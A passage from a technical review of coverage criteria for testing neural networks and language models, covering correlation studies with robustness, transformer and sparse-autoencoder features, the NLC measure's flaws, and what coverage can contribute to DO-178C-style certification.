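| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
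| SADL-1, house numbers | Coverage-guided | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| SADL-1, house numbers | PGD | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Retraining mostly helped against the kind of images used in it. Coverage-guided retraining gave the networks almost no protection against PGD. On house numbers, it raised accuracy on ordinary images for all three networks, whereas retraining with PGD lowered it. On CIFAR-10, however, coverage-guided retraining left VGG-16 with 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues say the large changes that DeepHunter makes to images made training unstable.

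In a further experiment, they enlarged each training set in ten steps, each time adding 250 adversarial examples, chosen to raise coverage the most, and retraining the network. Coverage grew throughout, but on LeNet-1 none of the measures of robustness improved steadily, and the other networks showed a similar pattern. Most correlations between coverage and robustness were low. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell from it whether choosing by coverage was better or worse than choosing at random.

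Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 100 networks. They trained 25 on digits or CIFAR-10, then retrained each three times, using adversarial examples from a different attack each time. They measured robustness with two quantities that don't depend on any one attack. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an input that can alter the label, so a higher score indicates greater robustness.

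Dong and colleagues' best-known result comes from running the same standard test set through every network. Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to have slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29, and neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Because only the networks differed, and not the test suite, this result doesn't show whether high-coverage suites find more faults. It is relevant to Usman and colleagues' later suggestion that developers could use coverage to choose between networks, and it gives little reason to do so, at least for neuron-level criteria.

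They also compared each retrained network's change in robustness with the increase in coverage from adding the adversarial examples to the test set. The increase in coverage did not correlate positively with the change in robustness for any criterion, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative. Because all these examples came from attacks that did not use coverage, the comparison doesn't test coverage-guided retraining either. It does suggest that a tester cannot use a rise in coverage to predict how much retraining on a set of examples will improve robustness.

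Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining a network differs from fixing a bug. A bug fix normally changes only one part of a program, but retraining can adjust every weight. The retrained network may therefore behave like a new one, with new failures that the old tests were not designed to find.

(Both teams use Kendall's rank correlation, which usually gives smaller numbers than Spearman's for the same data. Their shared cut-off of 0.4 for a moderate correlation is therefore stricter than the same cut-off in the study by Chen and colleagues.)

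### How much of this applies to SS coverage

Neither of these retraining studies measured an MC/DC-style criterion. Yan and colleagues give no reason. Dong and colleagues list MC/DC among the criteria others had proposed, but it isn't one of the eight they calculated.

The failure of so many criteria is weaker evidence that SS coverage would also fail than it would be if those criteria were independent of one another. Both teams found that many neuron-level criteria tend to rise and fall together, while boundary coverage and strong activation coverage form a separate group. Six criteria with similar results may therefore amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence. Neither team checked whether SS coverage behaves like either group.

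Nor does it help that SS coverage subsumes neuron coverage, because these studies compare suites with only partial coverage.

Adding SS coverage to the same experiments might not settle the question. When Usman and colleagues tested it with whole feature maps, every suite of 800 natural digits had zero SS coverage, and coverage that is the same for every suite can't be correlated with faults. Using single neurons as features would avoid some of those zeros but require much more computation. The experiments would also need to control suite size even more strictly than for neuron coverage, because doubling a suite roughly quadruples the number of test pairs that could cover something.

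A fairer experiment would run the same search with and without the goal of covering feature pairs, allow both the same number of attempts, and count distinct faults as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do. This would test Sun and colleagues' proposal to generate tests for uncovered pairs. Chen and colleagues measured their correlation of −0.54 on suites that contained no tests generated for that purpose.

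### The same dispute about code

Research on programs is less settled than Yan and colleagues suggest when they describe the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. The results above are therefore not enough to conclude that coverage works for programs but fails for networks.

Chen and colleagues summarise two studies that, like their own, controlled for test suite size. Namin and Andrews found that coverage of C and C++ programs was sometimes correlated with how well a suite detected faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a low to moderate correlation for Java programs. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite the Java study as a reason to be sceptical of code coverage, and present their own result as consistent with it.

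Higher coverage does not reliably find more faults in either programs or neural networks. In both fields, some of the apparent benefit of coverage comes from suite size, because larger suites have higher coverage. When researchers control for size, code coverage still has a modest positive correlation with fault detection at least some of the time, while for neuron coverage the sign of the correlation often depends on the attack, the threshold or the network. Code coverage is also useful regardless of any correlation, because a gap in it can reveal a missing requirement, which an inactive neuron cannot.

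Researchers studying ordinary software rarely have hundreds of real test suites for one program, so they often create "pseudo" suites by sampling from a larger pool of tests. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that these suites produce stronger correlations than the original ones do. Their own suites for neural networks, and those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, are also random samples. If the same bias applies to networks, the weak correlations in these studies may still be overstated.

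The number of assertions in a test suite was a better predictor for Java programs, according to a study by Zhang and Mesbah (2015) that Chen and colleagues also summarise. Assertions are the statements in a test that check whether the program's result is right, and their number was strongly correlated with the suite's effectiveness. For a network, the nearest equivalent is a trustworthy label for each test input, and none of the structural criteria takes such labels into account.

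## Whether the criteria carry over to large language models

Most of the networks in these experiments classify images. A large language model predicts text one token at a time, and its layers don't form the simple stack that the criteria assume. To measure its coverage, researchers first have to decide what counts as a neuron and when a neuron is active.

### Neurons and signs in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. If h is the list that enters a block, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage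 Criteria for Large Language Models*, write the block as

h′ = attention(h) + h

next h = feed-forward(h′) + h′

Each transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, which breaks an assumption behind the MC/DC-style criteria. In a plain feedforward network, everything that affects a decision neuron passes through the layer before it, so a tester who changes one neuron in that layer and holds the rest fixed has held everything else fixed too. In a transformer, a neuron in block 10 also receives what blocks 1 to 8 added, and attention brings in values from other tokens. Two tests could agree on every other neuron in block 9 and still differ in all of these other inputs.

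The feed-forward layer looks most like an ordinary network, with weighted sums, an activation function and a second round of weighted sums. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the activation function, the feed-forward layer and the attention layer as neurons. They leave out the values used within attention to calculate which tokens are relevant to one another. Of the values they count, only the outputs of the activation function can be on or off in the usual sense, because the others are sums whose sign doesn't show whether anything has switched.

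A text of 100 tokens also gives each neuron 100 values instead of one. Ren and colleagues average them, much as testers of image networks average a feature map over positions in the picture. This is convenient, but it would make SS coverage unworkable with ReLU, because the average is zero only if the neuron is off for every token. If each neuron had an independent 7 per cent chance of being on for each token, its chance of staying off throughout a 128-token text would be about 9 in 100,000. Nearly every neuron would then have a sign of +1 on nearly every text, and almost no pair of tests would show a sign change.

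*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats each step of text generation separately. One of its criteria counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold at any step, and another requires this at more than a set number of steps. Coverage under the first, more lenient criterion rises quickly. On a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, it reached 90.8 per cent with 1,000 test prompts derived from a single category of question, and 99.6 per cent with all categories.

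Most current models don't use ReLU either. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), they typically use smooth functions called SiLU and GELU and never output an exact zero. SiLU multiplies u by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with u, so a negative u gives a small negative output. *ProSparse* (2024) describes the most widely adopted feed-forward layer, which multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, v. With SiLU, two neurons might look like this:

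| u | v | SiLU(u) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

If the sign is that of the output, the first neuron is off and the second is on, although the first passes on a value more than six times as large. If the sign is that of u, the first is on and the second is off. A tester could instead call a neuron off when its output is close to zero. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) gives some support for this, since removing the smallest outputs from Llama 2 made a negligible difference until more than about 70 per cent of the neurons were off. But the tester then has to choose the cut-off, and a neuron below it still passes something on. SS coverage already allowed the values of neurons that stay on to vary between two tests, and without exact zeros the values of those that stay off can vary as well.

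Some models are exceptions. *BitSparse* (2026) finds that 92.7 per cent of activations are exactly zero in Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights and biases) that uses the square of ReLU. The original definition of a sign works for this model, at least for one token at a time.

### The cost of SS coverage

Ren and colleagues left SS coverage out of their study because of the computation it requires, which grows with the square of the number of tests. A suite of 5,000 tests contains 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 pairs of tests. Two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each contain 4,096² = 16,777,216 pairs of neurons, one from each layer. Checking every pair of neurons on every pair of tests would take about 210 trillion checks for these two layers, and a model has dozens of layers.

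The measurement takes less computation than that figure suggests. Only test pairs that switch exactly one neuron in the condition's layer can count, so a program can discard all the others first. The signs of 4,096 neurons fit into 64 integers of 64 bits each, so comparing all the test pairs for one layer takes about 800 million simple operations, or roughly a second on a modern computer.

The bigger obstacle is that hardly any test pairs would pass. For images, testers got around this by changing the pixels very slightly. The smallest possible change to a text is one character, which usually changes at least one token. Suppose such a change flipped just 1 per cent of the 4,096 signs, independently. The chance that exactly one flips would be

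4,096 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 5 in 10¹⁷

Neurons don't switch independently, so the true chance that only one switches could be much higher than an estimate that assumes they do. However, a tester can't nudge text gradually, as they can an image, until a single neuron switches. They could nudge the numbers that represent the tokens, but the result would no longer correspond to any text.

Causality-aware coverage, which is meant to recover the network's connections from the whole test suite, stayed in the study. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of tests. For 5,000 tests and a layer of 4,096 neurons, calculating how the neurons vary together takes about 42 billion steps, roughly 5,000 times fewer than the naive count for SS coverage. Testing each connection adds more steps.

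Zhou and colleagues rejected causality-aware coverage as suitable only for small networks, with running times hundreds of times longer than those of neuron coverage. They also rejected boundary and multisection coverage, because finding each neuron's range would mean running all the training data through the model. In their experiments, the internal values for just 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes. They did not include SS coverage in their comparison.

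### Errors compared with harmless changes

Ren and colleagues describe six language models, but their main results cover three: BERT, with 110 million parameters, T5, with 220 million, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These are small and old compared with the models in use in late 2026; BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 2 from 2023. The researchers trained them further on four classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing, and on translation and summarisation.

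The study used 11 coverage settings on each of the three models, for a total of 33 configurations. The settings were neuron coverage at three thresholds, multisection coverage with three numbers of sections, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causality-aware coverage, and two versions of NLC, which is based on how the neurons in a layer vary together.

Earlier studies often added adversarial examples to a test suite and took the rise in coverage as a good sign. To add a control, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. In one, small changes to characters or words did not change the model's answer. In the other, similar changes made the answer wrong. For instance, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question had no effect on the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. If coverage responds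 to errors, the second copy should raise it more than the first.

The table shows the rise in percentage points for some of the criteria, first for harmless changes and then for errors. BERT is an encoder, which processes a text as a whole. Llama 2 is a decoder, which generates text token by token, and T5 has both an encoder and a decoder.

| Criterion | Decoder | Encoder | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
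| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| 100-section coverage | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Averaged over all 33 configurations, adding harmlessly changed texts raised coverage by 4.6 points, and adding texts that fooled the model raised it by 4.8. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.28 points in one place and 0.32 in another, but the individual results average to 0.23. About 95 per cent of the rise would therefore have happened even if none of the added texts had fooled the model.

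The remaining difference is probably not due to chance, since it was statistically significant on every architecture for every criterion in the table except boundary coverage. If the attacks changed more of each text than the harmless edits did, that could explain some of the difference. Causality-aware coverage does better in relative terms than the average suggests, because on decoders errors added several times as much coverage as harmless changes did. But its starting level is very low, since the original texts recovered less than 3 per cent of the connections.

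### Variety in the test suite

The same criteria were much better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with a set of the same size made up of a small sample and many slightly altered copies of it. They expected a larger set of such copies to rank between the two. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 26 of the 33 configurations for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most of the failures came from NLC or from neuron coverage at low thresholds, where every set already covered nearly everything.

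To test the effect of class balance, they measured coverage on 2,500 texts of one class, then 5,000 texts of that class, then 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose at each step in 30 of the 33 configurations. On Llama 2, boundary coverage rose from 31.3 to 32.7 per cent when the number of texts doubled, and to 45.0 per cent when half of the 5,000 came from a second class. Unlike Sun and colleagues' experiment with growing sets of digits, this one separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, but it tests none of their criteria.

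This test is easy, however, because a tester with labelled texts can count the classes in a suite from their labels and find near-copies by comparing the texts. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed kinds of variety that nobody had thought to label.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for texts that fool a classifier. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 texts that fooled the classifier. A search that kept any text that raised neuron coverage, and changed it further, produced 1,604. Boundary coverage produced 1,815, strong activation coverage 1,801, and all three together 2,045, which is 29 per cent more than random changes.

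This result favors coverage more than that of *DeepXplore*, where adding the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements. But the guided search built on texts it had already changed, while the random search changed the originals, so the guided texts may have accumulated more changes. A fairer baseline would also build on changed texts, but choose at random which ones to keep. Xie and colleagues included such a baseline when they used their criteria to guide a search, and they report a higher success rate than several competing methods.

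Ren and colleagues conclude that the criteria work about equally well at all the sizes they tested, from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. Three models are weak evidence for that, especially since each has a different architecture. The study also can't show how well the criteria work in much larger models.

### Depth in image networks

An earlier study varied the size of the network more systematically, though with images. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* ran standard test sets through ten networks from three families. LeNet networks recognised digits, while VGG and ResNet networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was as follows:

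| Family | Layers | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5, 6, 7 | 23.8%, 59.4%, 67.1% |
| VGG | 11, 13, 16, 19 | 48.2%, 46.7%, 45.8%, 41.5% |
| ResNet | 21, 37, 54 | 75.4%, 71.8%, 58.9% |

The paper concludes that neuron coverage falls as networks get deeper, but in LeNet it rises steeply. At a threshold of 0.3, it hardly changes with depth in VGG or ResNet. A deeper network can therefore have higher, lower or similar coverage on the same 10,000 images, depending on its family and the threshold. A developer who replaces a network with a deeper one can't reuse the old coverage target.

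The study applies the MC/DC-style criteria only to the three LeNet networks, so its deepest network for SS coverage has seven layers, not 54. SS coverage grows slowly with the size of the suite. Going from 100 to 6,400 images multiplies the number of test pairs by about 4,100, but SS coverage rose from 1.9 to 5.8 per cent on the five-layer network, from 14.4 to 35.7 per cent on the six-layer one and from 1.9 to 11.9 per cent on the seven-layer one. If large language models behaved similarly, raising SS coverage by adding ordinary text would take a very large amount of it.

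### Features from sparse autoencoders

Some of these difficulties come from using neurons as the units. One neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, and one idea may involve many neurons. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models often use a sparse autoencoder to look for better units. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's internal values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. (These learned features are directions in the space of neuron outputs, so they differ from the sets of neurons that Sun and colleagues call features.)

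Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a simple version. If x is the model's list of values for a token and W is a table of learned weights, the autoencoder calculates

z = ReLU(xW) and then x̂ = zWᵀ

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most entries of z end up at zero. There are many more features than neurons, so individual features can be narrow. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) rated such features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. The ReLU also sets inactive features to exactly zero, so a learned feature is either on or off even when the model's own neurons are not.

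Li and colleagues define a coverage measure on these features. A text activates a feature if the feature exceeds a threshold on at least one token. Another language model picks out the features that matter for the task. In detecting toxic requests, for example, one relevant feature responds to questions about robbery and burglary, while an irrelevant one responds to the word "According". Their "feature activation coverage" is then

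FAC = relevant features that the new data activates / relevant features that a large reference dataset activates

This is neuron coverage with learned features in place of neurons. It measures coverage against a better total, because every feature counted is active somewhere in the reference data, whereas a network may contain neurons that no sensible input activates.

To improve training data, they used the measure to find missing features and had a language model write examples that activate them. On toxicity detection, the correlation between coverage and performance was 0.95. Performance also rose with the share of missing features that the new examples covered, even when the number of examples was fixed at 200. On instruction following, 2,000 of their examples did about as well as 300,000 from another method.

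These results are impressive, but they concern training. An example that activates a missing feature can teach the model something, but in a test suite it is useful only if it might reveal a fault. Li and colleagues don't examine whether such examples reveal faults. They also acknowledge that features from a single layer may be too limited for complex reasoning.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to test suites made up of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusal to help. It runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and finds the 64 directions in which the model's internal values vary most, rather than using an autoencoder. Adding harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones raised scores on its six criteria by 0.76 per cent on average, compared with 21.56 per cent for five neuron-level criteria. The neuron-level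 increase would mislead a tester who wants to know how well a suite probes harmful requests, although a measure of general variety should rise when a new kind of prompt is added.

One of the six, pairwise concept coverage, is the closest existing measure to a criterion for pairs of learned features. It counts how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of 64 directions exceed a threshold together on at least one prompt. The two directions belong to the same layer, and the criterion doesn't measure whether one affects the other. It was also a weak indicator of a test suite's quality. On one benchmark, adding successful jailbreaks raised coverage by 6.9 per cent on average, compared with 6.0 per cent for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. On one of the three models, the starting suite already covered almost every pair.

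### Whether learned features are stable

Coverage needs a fixed list of items. A network's neurons are at least fixed, but the features a sparse autoencoder finds can change between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random initialisation. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Two testers who each trained an autoencoder could therefore measure the same test suite on the same model against largely different lists.

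The share of stable features depends on how many features may be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent were stable with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128 and almost none with 256. It also finds that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features will reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones have little effect individually. A tester might therefore reasonably list only the stable features.

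Even a stable feature may fail to respond when it should. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People who compared the failed texts with the originals mostly found them indistinguishable. A test suite could therefore contain the right kind of text for one of these features and still show a gap in coverage. The 82 features are only about 6 per cent of the interpretable ones, but the researchers had already filtered out most of their original sample, and sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew larger.

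### Effects between learned features

Nobody appears to have published a coverage criterion that requires tests to show one learned feature affecting another. Such a criterion would be the natural successor to SS coverage, and researchers already measure such effects to understand models. *Sparse Feature Circuits* builds causal graphs of learned features, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) ranks pairs of features by how strongly they interact, averaged over 10,000 tokens. Neither paper turns its findings into a list of test requirements.

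The rule that only one condition may switch would be hard to follow. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) fixes the number of active features directly. If exactly 64 features are active at every token, one can't switch on unless another switches off, so no two real inputs could switch only one feature. A tester would have to patch the feature, which could create a state that no text produces.

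The number of pairs would also be enormous. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and two layers with that many features each would have 256 trillion pairs between them. Most of those pairs presumably have no effect worth testing, so a tester could start from a causal graph and list only the connections it contains. But *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one leading method of drawing such graphs gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. The list would also contain only effects found on inputs researchers already had, so a test suite could cover the whole list and still miss effects that appear only on unfamiliar text.

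## What a coverage figure can contribute to certification

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, as a way for manufacturers to show that airborne software is safe enough to fly. It sorts software into five levels by the worst outcome a failure could cause. Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, requires MC/DC. Level B requires decision coverage, Level C requires statement coverage, and Levels D and E have no structural coverage requirement.

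Test hours alone could never give the assurance that Level A needs. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 3/n times an hour. Showing that software meets the limit this way would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of non-stop running. DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software and relies on evidence, including coverage, about how people specified, wrote and checked it.

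### How engineers use a gap in code

Suppose a flight computer has a branch for the case where two airspeed sensors disagree, and none of the tests written from the requirements has run it. Under DO-178C, someone has to find out why:

- A requirement covers disagreeing sensors, but nobody wrote a test for it. The engineers write one.
- The branch does something the aircraft needs, but no requirement mentions it. They add the requirement and then a test.
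- The branch is left over from an earlier design, so they delete it.

(Some code belongs to an option that this aircraft doesn't have. It can stay if the engineers show that it can't run by accident.)

By the end of coverage analysis, every item is either covered or has a written explanation, so a regulator learns little from the final percentage. The benefit comes from what engineers find when they investigate the gaps.

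### What an uncovered feature pair would mean

Now suppose the software is a network that finds runways in camera images, and no two images in the test suite SS-cover a particular pair of neurons. The engineers can try the same three explanations.

The gap might mean that a requirement is missing, but it doesn't indicate which one. The requirements concern things like finding a runway from five kilometres away in light rain, and nobody wrote either neuron to meet one of them.

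If a test is missing, a solver may be able to generate one, but it will probably be a near-copy of an existing image with the same expected answer. Adding it raises the coverage figure without anyone learning why the original tests missed the pair, which is the habit Hayhurst and colleagues warned against.

An uncovered pair of neurons might be unnecessary. The closest thing to dead code is a neuron that stays off for every possible input, because deleting it changes nothing. A neuron that was off in every test may still turn on for other inputs, so deleting it could change the network's answers. An uncovered pair is weaker grounds for deletion, since both neurons may be active and useful in combination with others.

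Some pairs are also impossible to cover. Take a decision neuron with the sum d = 2c1 + 3c2 + 1, where c1 and c2 are outputs after the ReLU. Those outputs are never negative, so d is always at least 1 and the neuron never switches off. No tests can SS-cover or VS-cover a pair with this decision neuron. With mixed weights and several layers, the tester has to prove that no suitable input exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is even harder in theory for ordinary programs, because no algorithm can always decide whether a piece of code is reachable. In practice, people write safety-critical code to be readable, so an engineer can often settle the question by reading it.

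The number of coverage gaps would also be a problem. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with growing sets of digits, natural images reached at most about 30 per cent SS coverage. For their network with 152 hidden neurons and 3,490 pairs, that leaves more than 2,400 uncovered pairs to explain.

The *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (2021) from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) suggests that neuron coverage may be most useful as a warning when a test suite falls short, because full coverage at a threshold of zero is so easy to reach. This more modest use of coverage gaps seems right. If 10,000 varied images leave a tenth of the neurons off, either the images lack something or the network contains neurons that do very little, and both are worth knowing. SS coverage makes a poor warning because natural images would nearly always fall short of full coverage.

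### What a stopping rule needs

Even if nobody can interpret the gaps, a tester might still want a number that shows when to stop. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out three properties that such a number needs:

- Adding tests never lowers it. If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
- The order of the tests makes no difference.
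- It has a known maximum, so that testers can express their progress as a percentage.

Their target is a measure called NLC, short for "neural coverage", from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, by Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang. Yuan and colleagues argue that a neuron is a poor counterpart to a program statement. A statement that doesn't run has no effect, but a neuron below the activation threshold can still influence the answer. (With ReLU and a threshold of zero, it can't.) They also object to cutting continuous outputs into "on" and "off", and to making testers choose thresholds. NLC has no such settings. For a layer of m neurons it is

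NLC = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of neurons i and j in the layer, including each neuron with itself. Covariance measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The score for the network is the total over all layers.

For a single neuron, NLC is just the variance. Kim and colleagues take two tests on which the neuron outputs +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 gives

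(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains everything in the smaller one and might test the network better, but its score is more than a third lower.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to update the score only when a test raises it and to ignore the test otherwise. The score then can't fall during a run, but it depends on which tests come first. The table shows the same four tests run one at a time in three orders, always keeping the first test:

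| Order of outputs | Tests ignored | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | None | 62.5 |
| +5, −10, +10, −5 | −5 | 72.2 |
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | +5, −5 | 100 |

To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and measured NLC each time. The next table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores, as a percentage of the highest:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
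|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet V2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A gap of 10 per cent may not matter to a researcher who wants a rough comparison. But if a certificate required a minimum score, a developer could pass by reshuffling the files until one order reached it.

If NLC were defined as the highest score that any subset of the tests gives, adding tests could never lower it and their order would not matter, but for one neuron it would no longer reflect how outputs are distributed, as NLC is meant to. The highest-scoring subset would always be just the largest and smallest outputs, so the score would be (largest − smallest)² / 4, and a thousand tests with outputs in between would add nothing. With many neurons, the tester would also have to search an enormous number of subsets. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure based on volume might have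 the first two properties, but warn that it could be hard to compute and to read as a percentage.

NLC also has no maximum. According to Kim and colleagues, Yuan's team replied that coverage for networks is not directly comparable to coverage for software and that developers should try to make NLC as high as possible. That is a reasonable goal for a search program, and Kim and colleagues accept this use apart from the problem of falling scores, but it doesn't help someone decide whether testing is finished.

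The formula has another problem, which a layer of two neurons is enough to show. Suppose two tests give outputs of (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Both variances are 4, the covariance is 4, and NLC is 16/4 = 4. If we add the two missing combinations, (2, −2) and (−2, 2), the variances stay at 4, the covariance drops to 0, and NLC falls to 8/4 = 2. A suite that covers all four combinations therefore scores half as much as one that covers two, and the update rule would ignore both new tests. NLC gives the higher score to neurons that always move together, although Yuan and colleagues were right to want a measure that takes account of how neurons vary together.

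Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance table, which in this example rises from 0 to 16. They admit that the determinant would still lack the three properties. They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total NLC in every case, so the total shows little about the rest of the network. They advise reporting each layer separately, much as software tools report coverage file by file.

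Kim and colleagues also doubt the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues judged criteria partly by whether they ranked 10,000 real images above a set made from noisy copies of 100 images, and Ren and colleagues later used a similar ranking for language models. Kim and colleagues object that variety depends on how one measures it, and that a varied suite of unusual inputs could leave most ordinary cases untested. They consider a ranking safe only when each suite contains the one before it. The warning is fair, but the rankings still have some value, since a tester would want to know if a measure scored 100 images and their copies above 10,000 different ones.

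### The MC/DC-style criteria as a stopping rule

In theory, all four MC/DC-style criteria have the three properties. Adding a test leaves the earlier tests in place, so any feature pair they covered stays covered. The formula includes every combination of tests, so their order does not matter, and the maximum coverage is 100 per cent.

Neuron coverage and multisection coverage have the same properties, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the fixed thresholds that Yuan's team wanted to remove. They write that none of the other criteria they examined has NLC's shortcoming, but the method in *TensorFuzz* has a similar one. It ignores inputs too near to ones already recorded, so its count can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose the required distance is 1 and three inputs lie at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line. In that order, the first and third count. If the input at 0.6 comes first, it is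 the only one that counts.

The MC/DC-style criteria can lose these properties in practice. DeepConcolic doesn't compare a user's initial images with one another, so the three toy-network tests that gave 22 per cent SS coverage earlier would give 0 per cent if a user supplied them all at the start.

Some value functions can also make coverage fall when a test is added. Suppose a tester counts a change as significant if it is at least half the range of outputs seen in the test suite. A change of 6 counts when the range is 10, but no longer counts if a new test widens the range to 20. Taking the range from the training data and keeping it fixed avoids this.

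The known maximum of 100 per cent is of limited use, because some pairs may be impossible to cover and nobody knows how many. Removing every pair that the solver fails to cover would inflate the figure. If a suite covers 80 of 100 pairs and the solver fails on 15 of the rest, removing those 15 raises coverage from 80 to 94 per cent without any new tests. A weaker solver would fail on more pairs and so produce a higher figure. An assessor would need to see a proof that each removed pair is impossible, just as an engineer has to explain each gap in code coverage.

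Having all three properties doesn't make a measure worth using. For example, a tester could count how many different letters the test images' file names start with. That number would never fall as images were added, wouldn't depend on their order and couldn't exceed 26.

### What the standards contain

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) describes neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage and several related measures in about a page, followed by a short clause on how effective they are. It is a Technical Report, which ISO and IEC use for information such as the state of the art, so products do not have to comply with it.

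The consultancy Johner Institute complains in *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software* that the ISO/IEC report gives each measure a couple of sentences and doesn't explain which kinds of input or network it is valid for. For example, counting a neuron as active when its output is above zero may make sense for ReLU but fails for the sigmoid function, whose output is always above zero. Any single test would then give full coverage.

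ISTQB's 2021 syllabus has a similar list. It notes that there is little objective evidence for any of these measures, or for statement and decision coverage after more than 50 years of use. It also misdefines sign-sign coverage by requiring the other neurons in the second layer, instead of the first, to keep their signs.

This slip matters because the criterion resembles MC/DC only if the other neurons in the first layer keep their signs. Between the inputs (0.4, 1.4) and (0, −1) in the toy network, c1, c2 and c3 all change sign. In the next layer, d1 goes from 7 to −14, while d2 and d3 stay on. These two tests could cover d1 with any of the three condition neurons under the syllabus's wording, but they cover nothing under Sun and colleagues' definition.

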